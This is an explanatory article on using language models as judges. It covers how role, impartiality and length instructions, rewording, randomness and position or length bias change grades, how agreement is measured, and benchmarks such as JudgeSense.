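# How role, impartiality and length instructions change the grades language models give to text

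## What a judge prompt contains and what its wording can change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A model used this way is called a judge. It reads an essay, a summary or another model's answer and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as "correct", or a choice between two texts. The judge prompt is everything the judge receives besides the text it grades. Many judge prompts open with a role ("you are an expert evaluator"), ask for impartiality, and limit the length of the judge's reply. People who rely on the grades have reason to ask whether these instructions change them, and how.

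Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, represent judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the model P generates an evaluation E from the input x combined with a context C. Role, impartiality and length instructions are all part of C, so a clean test of their wording varies C while holding the text and the model fixed.

Models are used as judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, which works badly for stories or advice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the founding evidence that a model could stand in for people. On answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the votes without a tie, while the experts agreed with one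 another in 81%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, but the practice spread, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports hundreds of documented industrial deployments.

### Grading one text or comparing two

In pointwise grading the judge scores one text by itself, while in pairwise comparison it picks the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems, so comparing every pair of ten systems takes 45 judgments per question, while grading each system separately takes ten.

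Pointwise grading is cheaper than pairwise comparison but often too coarse to separate similar texts. *PersEvalBench* (2026) ran both methods on the same 403 pairs of chatbot responses, in which only one response per pair used the user's history appropriately. Pointwise scores put the right response ahead on 63.0% of the pairs and tied on 35.9%, whereas pairwise comparison was right on 89.0%. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), however, the two methods agreed with human graders about equally well, partly because many models gave every reply the same score. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did vary its scores, matched the humans better on coherence when it graded pointwise.

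Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that different judges favour different systems under pointwise scoring, and that adding more questions cannot remove this disagreement. Pairwise comparison nearly removed it, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

A prompt's wording can raise or lower pointwise grades overall. The same shift may not show up in pairwise verdicts, because a judge that becomes harsher on both texts may still pick the same winner.

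### The parts of the prompt

Zheng and colleagues published prompt templates with MT-Bench, including one for grading single answers and one for comparing pairs. These templates became a model for later judge prompts.

| Part | Single answer | Pair of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "impartial judge" | "impartial judge" |
| Task | evaluate the quality of the response | choose the assistant that answers better |
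| Criteria | helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | the same six |
| Length of reply | a "short explanation" | a "short explanation" |
| Cautions | "Be as objective as possible" | the same, plus warnings about order, length and the assistants' names |
| Scale | 1 to 10 | A, B or tie |
| Output format | rating in double square brackets | letter in double square brackets |

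The output format lets the software find the verdict in the reply. The other parts can affect the judgment, and they can conflict. The pairwise template has level of detail among its criteria but also contains a warning not to be influenced by length, although more detail usually takes more words. It also contains both a general impartiality instruction to be objective and separate warnings about three known biases, which involve order, length and names.

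Later prompts have added some parts and dropped others. The prompts in *JudgeMoE* (2026) have a slot for an optional reference answer. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) defines each band of a 0–100 scale, while the MT-Bench templates leave the judge to decide what the scores mean.

Recent judge prompts still reuse phrases from MT-Bench. A baseline prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) repeats the role, the six criteria, the scale and the line on objectivity almost word for word. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) keeps the role, the criteria and the warning about length, but requires a yes-or-no answer. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) is a "helpful assistant acting as an impartial judge" and, unlike the MT-Bench judge, gives its decision before its explanation. Because a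 model generates text in order, an explanation written after the decision cannot inform it. This reuse is not evidence that the impartiality wording works, and some prompts omit it. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes an "expert AI evaluator" role, four criteria, a scale from 0 to 100 and a ban on explanation, but does not mention fairness.

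In a judge prompt, "length" can mean the length of the texts being compared, as in the MT-Bench warning, or the length of what the judge writes, as in a length limit. Prompt writers can set a length limit in several ways. A stated word limit, or a vague word like "short", is a request that the judge may exceed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked for short explanations and got between 90 and 540 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A token cap is a software setting that cuts off the output at a fixed point, even if the judge hasn't finished. A reasoning budget limits how much the model can reason before its visible answer begins.

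### Four effects of a change in wording

Suppose human graders give five essays 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3 on a ten-point scale, and one language model then grades them under three different prompts. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Essay E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Prompt 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6.2 |
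| Prompt 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Prompt 3 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6.2 |

Prompt 2 causes a level shift by taking one point off every essay. The ranking stays the same, so A still comes first, but essay D now fails if the pass mark is 5. Prompt 3 reorders the essays, putting B above A, but leaves the average unchanged. A researcher who looked only at averages would miss this change.

A change of wording can also bring the judge's grades closer to the human reference or move them further from it, depending on what the grades were before. Prompt 2 makes the grades less accurate here because those from prompt 1 already matched the human reference. If they had been one point too high, the same deduction would have corrected them. Comparing the grades from two prompts is enough to detect a shift or a reordering, but deciding which prompt is better requires human grades or some other standard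 of correctness.

Finally, a prompt's wording can add randomness to the grades. A judge can give the same text different grades under the same prompt. If essay C gets 6, 6 and 6 on three runs under one wording and 4, 8 and 6 under another, the average is the same, but any single grade is less reliable under the second wording. Because grades can vary between runs, running each of two prompts once cannot establish how large the effect of wording is. Consistent grades can also be inaccurate. Tiwari had a small judge, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 responses three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the responses, but the judge's scores correlated only weakly with those of nine human graders.

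*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that judges can differ greatly in strictness while the usual agreement statistics barely change. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human grades all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human grades but failed on those of one of the harsher judges. These differences came from changing the model, not the wording, but a prompt that makes a judge stricter can push essays below the pass mark in the same way.

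Real shifts are rarely as even as the one in prompt 2. A judge cannot take a point off an essay that already has the lowest grade, so a downward shift pushes the grades of weak texts closer together. Sunkavalli also checked four sets of English school essays. In two sets, every judge was harsher on the better essays than on the weaker ones. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the opposite. Adding a constant to every grade will not undo a shift that varies with quality.

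### Measures of agreement

Five measures are enough to tell these effects apart, and the invented essays give a value for each.

| | Signed bias | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Spearman correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.09 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0 |

Signed bias is the judge's grade minus the human grade, averaged over the essays. It is positive when the judge is generous and negative when it is harsh. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so prompt 3 has a signed bias of zero even though four of its grades are wrong.

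Mean absolute error ignores the sign of each error, so grades that are too high don't cancel out grades that are too low. Tiwari's LLaMA judge had a signed bias of +23.04 points out of 100 and a mean absolute error of 27.71. The two figures are close because most of the judge's error came from grading too high.

RMSE, the root mean square error, squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. Five errors of one point give a mean absolute error of 1 and an RMSE of 1, while four perfect grades and one miss of five points give the same mean absolute error but an RMSE of 2.2. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias (the average signed error) plus the variance of the errors. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest judge graded 189 points too low on average and had an RMSE of 243. Removing that bias would still leave an RMSE of about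 153.

Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of grades. It is 1 when the judge and the humans order the texts identically and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. With n texts and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Under prompt 3, four essays move by one rank each, which gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Prompt 2 still has a correlation of 1, because shifting the level of the grades without changing their order doesn't affect this measure.

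Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders give exactly the same verdict, corrected for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If a judge and a human each pass 80 of 100 essays and agree on 84, observed agreement is 0.84. Two graders who passed 80% at random would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Under prompt 2 the judge never gives the same grade as the human, so kappa falls slightly below zero even though the rank correlation is perfect. In a milder example from *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. For ordered grades, many authors use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

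Raw agreement can considerably overstate how well a judge matches human verdicts. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably explain some of that drop, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie. With only two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70.

### Position bias and verbosity bias

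Position bias is a tendency to favour a text for its place in the prompt, usually the first of two. The standard test is to swap the texts and ask again. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tried this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Newer judges do much better in some tests. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for judges from 2026, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts out of 100 than repetition alone did, compared with 37 and 21 more for two older judges. Anand's gap of 8.6 points shows that the bias persists, and it probably matters most where the texts are close in quality. A consistent judge can also be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position.

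Verbosity bias is a preference for longer texts even when the extra length adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking 23 answers that contained a list and inserting a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Results from 2026 differ on the direction of the bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used ordinary answers, where extra length may carry extra content. With deliberately expanded answers, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found three judges that preferred the longer version, a Claude model that preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o close to neutral. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padded answers down, and even rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. A warning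 to ignore length would therefore have to counter a bias towards long answers in some judges and against them in others.

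## Separating the effect of wording from the judge's own randomness

Suppose a judge marks 100 essays as pass or fail, then marks them again under a reworded prompt, and 15 verdicts change. Some of those changes may be due to the judge's own randomness. If repeating the original prompt would also have changed 10 verdicts, the rewording accounts for only five.

In this invented case, 90% of the judge's verdicts stay the same when it receives an identical prompt twice (repeat agreement), and 85% stay the same when the second prompt asks the same thing in different words (rewording agreement). A study that reports only rewording agreement overstates the effect of wording by the amount the judge varies on its own.

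### How often judges change their own verdicts

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, although small rounding differences on the provider's servers can probably still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

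Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the resulting variation on 29 tasks, each with two competing answers. Two OpenAI models that are now dated, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate of a task is the share of runs that went against the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

Here N is the number of runs, and the three counts are the runs that ended in A, in B and in a tie. If A wins 40 runs out of 50 and B wins 10, the flip rate is 20%. Two runs picked at random disagree more often, with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, because either one can be the run that B wins. A flip rate of 20% therefore corresponds to a repeat agreement of 68%.

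The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were near it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the tasks had flip rates above 20%. One task reached 56%; a rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. Coding, writing and reasoning tasks were the least stable.

These figures are probably higher than a typical user would see. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and also shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias instead of chance.

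Setting the temperature to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though the verdicts on one task still split evenly. Sunkavalli found a similar effect in essay grading, where 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated grades, depending on the judge, came from using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero. Lowering the temperature made the grades more consistent but changed the judges' average strictness by at most 9 points on the 1,000-point scale.

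Another remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs to 95%. These figures are averages across tasks. The 14 most stable tasks reached 95% with three runs, but the other 15 tasks needed 15 runs to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

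None of this makes the verdicts more accurate. The LLaMA judge Tiwari tested repeated its scores more often than a second small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores were further from the human scores. Repeat agreement is only a baseline here for measuring the effect of wording.

### Subtracting the judge's own disagreement

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied such a baseline to judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent complied with a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by reordering clauses or moving the exceptions to the front. For the baseline, they gave each judge the original policy three times at temperature zero. In the table below, the first column is the sum of the other two.

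| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewriting and chance | Verdicts changed on an identical rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash look about equally sensitive to wording in the first column. After the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini's figure is too small to distinguish from zero, and Gemini's is about seven times as large. Claude Haiku changed the fewest verdicts overall, but rewriting accounts for most of the changes it made. These rankings may not carry over to other prompts. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest difference among the four smaller judges under this policy, but the largest when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with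 another policy.

The negative figure for GPT-5.6-sol looks odd, since rewording the policy should not make a judge agree with itself more. Chance could produce a difference this small. The study's design could also produce it, because Weng and colleagues measured repeat agreement only under the original policy. For example, a judge might say "safe" in 90% of runs under the original wording and in all runs under the new one. Two runs with the original wording would then agree 82% of the time, while one run with each wording would agree 90% of the time. Running each prompt more than once removes this problem.

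Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, does repeat both. JudgeSense is a benchmark for measuring how sensitive judges are to rewording, and its main measure is

ΔJSS = JSS − JSS_rep

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and JSS_rep is the share that stay the same when the identical prompt is repeated. ΔJSS is JSS minus JSS_rep, so a ΔJSS of −0.05 means rewording changed five more verdicts per 100 than repetition did.

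### What JudgeSense measured

The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. For each task, Bellibatlu wrote five short templates for the same question, and each item uses two of them. The judge receives each template twice, so the four calls per item measure agreement both between identical prompts and between differently worded ones. In the two tasks that compare texts, the benchmark also presents the texts in both orders, so that a preference for the first position is not mistaken for consistency. Bellibatlu tested 25 judges, all but one at temperature zero.

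The rewordings are slight: one factuality template begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins "Fact-check the statement below." None of the 20 templates assigns a role or asks for impartiality. The losses therefore show how much a judge's verdicts can change when the new wording isn't meant to add anything, which is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of instructions that do assign a role or ask for impartiality.

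Pooling the results requires care because the 25 judges are not independent. For example, three are Qwen 3 models of different sizes from the same vendor, and they probably share much of their training. Bellibatlu therefore treated the judges from each vendor as a cluster when calculating the uncertainty of the averages, which made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger.

A second difficulty is choosing a threshold to test the average losses against. Two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same distribution of verdicts, so with enough data any rewording will show some loss. Bellibatlu therefore tested whether the average loss was above 0.02, or two verdicts per 100, not just above zero.

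| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Judges included | Average ΔJSS | Standard error | Loss larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | a summary's score from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | 0.026 | yes |
| Factuality | whether a statement is correct | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | 0.012 | yes |
| Preference | which of two answers is better | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | 0.012 | not established |
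| Relevance | which of two passages suits a query better | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | 0.010 | not established |

All four tasks pass the test if every judge is treated as independent, but only coherence and factuality pass when judges are clustered by vendor. Preference falls just short and relevance falls well short. Rewording may still affect judges on those two tasks, because for 13 of the 20 judges on preference and 13 of the 24 on relevance, there was too little data to detect a loss as small as the one observed.

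The threshold is open to challenge because Bellibatlu chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, and only coherence would have passed at 0.05. The judges also include no OpenAI model, which is a large gap.

Coherence stands out partly because its scale has five points. A slight change in the judge's assessment can move a score from 3 to 4 while leaving a yes-or-no answer unchanged. When Bellibatlu merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, only about a third more than the loss on factuality. Most of the changes on the full scale were of a single point, but the larger figure still applies to anyone who uses that scale.

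### Why a noisy judge can look less sensitive

Subtraction corrects one error and can introduce another. On coherence, two of the judges had these results:

| Judge | Rewording agreement | Repeat agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

When the prompt was reworded, DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores changed on 38% of the summaries, compared with 21% for Claude Haiku. But DeepSeek's scores also changed on a third of the summaries when the same prompt was repeated, so there was little agreement left for a rewording to reduce. This is why DeepSeek appears about four times less sensitive to wording than Haiku if we look only at how many more scores changed with a reworded prompt than with a repeated one.

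The reason is visible in the mathematics. For a given summary, let p_k be the probability that the judge gives score k under the first prompt, and q_k the probability under the second. Two runs of the first prompt agree with probability Σp_k², two runs of the second with probability Σq_k², and one run of each with probability Σp_k q_k. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

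Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½Σ(p_k − q_k)²

ΔJSS estimates the average of this quantity over the items. It squares the differences between the probabilities, so many small shifts count for much less than a few complete ones.

Two hypothetical judges both lower their average score by 0.4 points when the prompt changes. The first always repeats its grades under the same prompt. It gives every summary a 4 under the old prompt, but gives 40% of them a 3 under the new one. Its repeat agreement is 1 and its rewording agreement is 0.6, so ΔJSS is −0.4. The second gives any summary a 4 with 70% probability and a 3 with 30% probability, and the new prompt reverses those odds. Its repeat agreement is 0.58 and its rewording agreement is 0.42, so ΔJSS is −0.16. The average drop is the same, but ΔJSS is less than half as large for the noisy judge.

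Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Flash differ in many ways besides noise, so testing one model under two conditions gives clearer evidence. Bellibatlu ran Claude Haiku again through an agent harness, a program that gave it the items in batches of 50 and allowed no control over temperature. On coherence, its repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and its rewording agreement from 0.792 to 0.560. The difference between the two shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, and it also shrank on the other three tasks, by between half and about 85%. A measurement made through one kind of software may therefore not hold when the same judge runs in another.

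To avoid misreading such cases, Bellibatlu doesn't interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90. Of the 98 combinations of judge and task with a result, 11 fall below this threshold, including DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence.

The bar excludes 11 results, six of them on coherence, where wording matters most, so the average loss of 0.181 describes only the 19 steadier judges. Small models may be the most likely to be excluded, since only the largest of the three Qwen 3 models has a usable coherence result. A user with a noisy judge learns that it is noisy, but not how much its grades depend on the prompt.

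The bar also doesn't make the remaining judges fully comparable. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 on coherence from a repeat agreement of 0.902, just above the bar, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 from a repeat agreement of 1. Some of that contrast may come from the difference in noise. It is therefore safest to read ΔJSS alongside the repeat agreement it came from. In the 33 of 98 combinations where repeat agreement is 0.99 or higher, the subtraction hardly changes anything, and the raw disagreement is already a fair measure. For noisier judges, comparing average grades over many runs of each prompt would show a shift in grade level that ΔJSS understates.

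### Whether the two prompts ask the same thing

A repeat baseline doesn't help if the second prompt asks a different question. The first version of JudgeSense, from April 2026, had this fault, and Bellibatlu has since withdrawn its data. One of its five factuality templates asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the response was wrong, while in the other four "yes" meant it was right. A judge that answered both kinds of question correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself.

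Five templates form ten pairs, four of which include the reversed template. If the benchmark used the pairs about equally often, even a perfect judge would have seemed to change its verdict on roughly 40% of them. Eight of the nine judges had a rate of almost exactly 37%. Bellibatlu rightly concluded that when very different models all show the same rate, the test is the likely cause.

The first version also failed to subtract repeat agreement, and its token cap of 20 sometimes cut off DeepSeek-R1 before it reached a verdict. It presented the texts in the comparison tasks in only one order. Eight of the nine judges answered "A" every time in both tasks, so their perfect rewording agreement could not show whether wording affected their verdicts.

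In the current version, all the templates for a task ask for the same answers with the same meaning. An early build of the new benchmark assigned the templates in a fixed rotation that happened to match the alternation of true and false statements, so the template revealed the right answer. A judge that always said "yes" would then have seemed to respond to the wording. Bellibatlu now assigns templates at random and balances true and false statements across them.

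Bellibatlu published all 40 pairs in the current version and ran an automatic check of their structure, but no person or model has independently confirmed that the paired templates ask the same thing. The preference templates ask for the "better" response, the "stronger" one or the one "of higher quality", and a judge might reasonably treat these as slightly different questions. Some of the measured loss could reflect these differences. A check by another model would not settle the matter, because GPT-4o-mini approved 494 of 500 pairs in the first version as equivalent, including most of those with the reversed template.

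Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including how strong its prohibitions were, what exceptions it allowed and who bore the burden of proof. A rewriting counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest with versions that passed. Some doubt remains about whether all the rewritings were equivalent, because moving the exceptions to the front changed more verdicts than the other rewritings classed as equivalent did, both for two of the four smaller judges and for GPT-5.4-mini's 500 records. Weng and colleagues concede that this move may alter which obligation stands out.

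### Wording tests without a repeat baseline

Yagubyan also tested wording in an experiment smaller than the main one, using ten questions and the same two OpenAI judges. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge" and the other asked the model to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator". Each judge ran 20 times on each question with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

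This result is weak evidence about the effect of role and impartiality instructions. The second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing. The experiment also didn't compare two batches of runs under the same prompt, and the majority on a close question can change by chance. If a judge prefers answer A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, two batches of 20 runs will have opposite majorities about 19% of the time, not counting ties. An unknown share of the five changes may be due to chance.

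In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a prompt change that moved more grades but had less effect on agreement with people. They were testing whether small prompt changes would upset Jury-on-Demand, a system that picks the judges predicted to be most reliable for each text. When they removed the list of valid scores from a prompt for grading how complete a summary was, an average of about 30% of the scores moved by one point.

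Li and colleagues compared both sets of scores from one of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human scores. For 439 of 495 summaries (88.7%), either both scores matched the human score or neither did. For the other 56, only one matched. The two findings are compatible because a score can change from one wrong value to another. If the human score is 5, a score that changes from 3 to 4 is closer but still doesn't match.

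"Both or neither" is a lenient test of stability because it ignores every change among the summaries on which the judge was wrong both times. Li and colleagues also report no repeat baseline for this comparison, so some of the 30% may be ordinary variation between runs. And a prompt without the list of valid scores contains less information than one with it, so the comparison tests a small omission more than rewording. Still, the result suggests that individual grades can change often while the judge's overall agreement with people stays roughly the same.

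### Sensitivity in the model being tested

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from the way software marks answers. For many benchmarks, the marking software searches for an answer in a fixed form or compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form can then receive no credit. If only one of two prompt templates elicits the expected form, the model's score differs between them even though its knowledge is the same.

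Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with the average Spearman correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

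Two further results support their explanation. On a set of mathematics problems, where the marking software could recognise equivalent expressions, its rankings were already as stable as a model judge's. Human annotators also found little variation in whether the answers were right. On 73% of the questions they checked, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The template still made some difference on about a quarter of the questions, so Hua and colleagues have shown that sensitivity was exaggerated but still present.

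This argument doesn't count against JudgeSense, because it concerns a different prompt. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions given to the model that answers the questions, and kept the judge's instructions the same within each benchmark. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, they changed how the text x was produced but not the judge's context C. The judge was also given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. Its consistency shows that a model judge can recognise the same answer in different forms. Their experiment did not test whether it would return the same verdict under a reworded judge prompt.

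Their warning about rigid matching does apply to judges in one respect, because software has to extract the judge's verdict. JudgeSense counts a reply that cannot be parsed as a changed verdict. On the relevance task, 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies could not be parsed under one template of each pair, and 12.2% under the other. The model also refused about a quarter of the requests, which concerned medical texts, and Bellibatlu left those out of the agreement figures. Sonnet's apparent loss of 0.158 on this task may therefore reflect the form of its replies more than any change in its judgment. Its repeat agreement of 0.789 is below the bar anyway, but a judge with fewer unparseable replies could clear the bar, and part of its measured sensitivity could still come from formatting.

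## Giving the judge a professional or expert role

A role such as "you are an expert dietitian" may call up standards that the model learned in training but that the prompt leaves out. It may also set a point of view, such as a clinician's or a patient's. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 "you are a search quality rater evaluating the relevance of web pages". Google uses that job title in its guidelines for human raters, which run to more than 170 pages. The researchers hoped the job title would call up those guidelines and the public discussion around them.

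A role may also have no effect if the criteria already state the standards the role is meant to invoke. If they don't, the model has to infer what the job implies and may rely on a stereotype of the profession.

Thomas and colleagues tested 32 prompts by switching five optional parts on and off, including a role for the judge. They compared GPT-4's labels for 3,000 query-document pairs with those of trained assessors. Adding the role to the barest prompt lowered agreement (kappa) from 0.38 to 0.32. Across all the prompts, the role lowered kappa by 0.04 on average, while asking the judge to score topicality and trustworthiness before its overall label raised kappa by 0.21. These results are now dated, and some of the gain may come from splitting the task into steps, but few studies test a role and named criteria in the same experiment.

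A role can give only the judge's identity, such as "a clinical psychologist", or it can also include a grading criterion, such as "a reviewer who penalises unsupported claims". The criterion could be given without the role, so if the grades change under the second kind of role, the identity may have had nothing to do with it.

### Five roles for judging search results

*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of role on judges that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. The baseline was UMBRELA, a standard relevance prompt, and the role prompts differed from it only by an added opening sentence that began "You are acting as".

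| Role | Who the judge is told to be |
|---|---|
| Query-aligned | a person whose background fits the query |
| Domain expert | a person with expertise in the query's field |
| Orthogonal | a person whose background is remote from the query |
| Evidence verification | an assessor who puts factual correctness, support and credible sources first |
| Global assessor | a professional search quality rater who follows standard web search guidelines |

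The researchers drew descriptions for the first three roles from PersonaHub, which has short sketches of invented people, and from an NVIDIA collection, which provided lists of job skills. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, the PersonaHub roles were a single parent who campaigns for education reform, a sociology professor and a designer of nightclub interiors. Three roles from each collection, plus the two fixed roles, made eight role prompts.

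The queries came from two collections of TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups submit search systems and human assessors grade the results. DL20 has 54 mostly short, factual queries and RAG24 has 86 longer, more open ones. All six judges date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The judges ran at temperature zero and received a summary of about 80 tokens in place of each document.

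Most grades stayed close to the baseline, especially those of the larger open models, and the roles mainly made judges slightly stricter or more lenient. The choice between the two collections mattered less than the role or the judge. Agreement with the human assessors, measured by weighted kappa, rose in only 26 of the 96 combinations of role prompt, judge and collection. It fell under every role for GPT-4o, by 0.043 to 0.116, and for Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.047 to 0.163. For GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, agreement changed by at most about 0.05 in either direction.

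Expertise explains little of this. The domain expert role raised agreement in 10 of 24 tests and the orthogonal role in 4 of 24, so a relevant background may be better than an irrelevant one. But the study's largest gain, 0.039, came from giving Qwen 2.5 72B an orthogonal role.

### Effects on the ranking of search systems

Relevance grades are mainly used to rank search systems, so the researchers also compared each judge's ranking with the one based on human grades. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.90 means the rankings agree on 95% of pairs. The table gives tau without a role and its range across the eight role prompts, followed by the average number of places a system moved when the judge received a role.

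| Judge | DL20: no role | DL20: with a role | DL20: places moved | RAG24: no role | RAG24: with a role | RAG24: places moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.866 to 0.952 | 1.56 | 0.903 | 0.857 to 0.944 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.928 | 0.932 to 0.951 | 1.10 | 0.913 | 0.896 to 0.922 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.932 | 0.911 to 0.946 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.922 to 0.958 | 2.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.936 | 0.921 to 0.942 | 0.86 | 0.902 | 0.892 to 0.953 | 0.75 |
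| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.627 to 0.849 | 5.19 | 0.853 | 0.741 to 0.824 | 4.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.896 | 0.812 to 0.932 | 2.15 | 0.925 | 0.834 to 0.968 | 2.01 |

Llama 3.1 8B was by far the least stable. At its lowest tau, 0.627, it agreed with the human ranking on about 81% of pairs, down from 95% without a role. The larger judges moved the 59 systems on DL20 by one or two places on average. Some of that movement may be chance, because Mohtadi and colleagues don't report how much the rankings change when the same prompt is run again.

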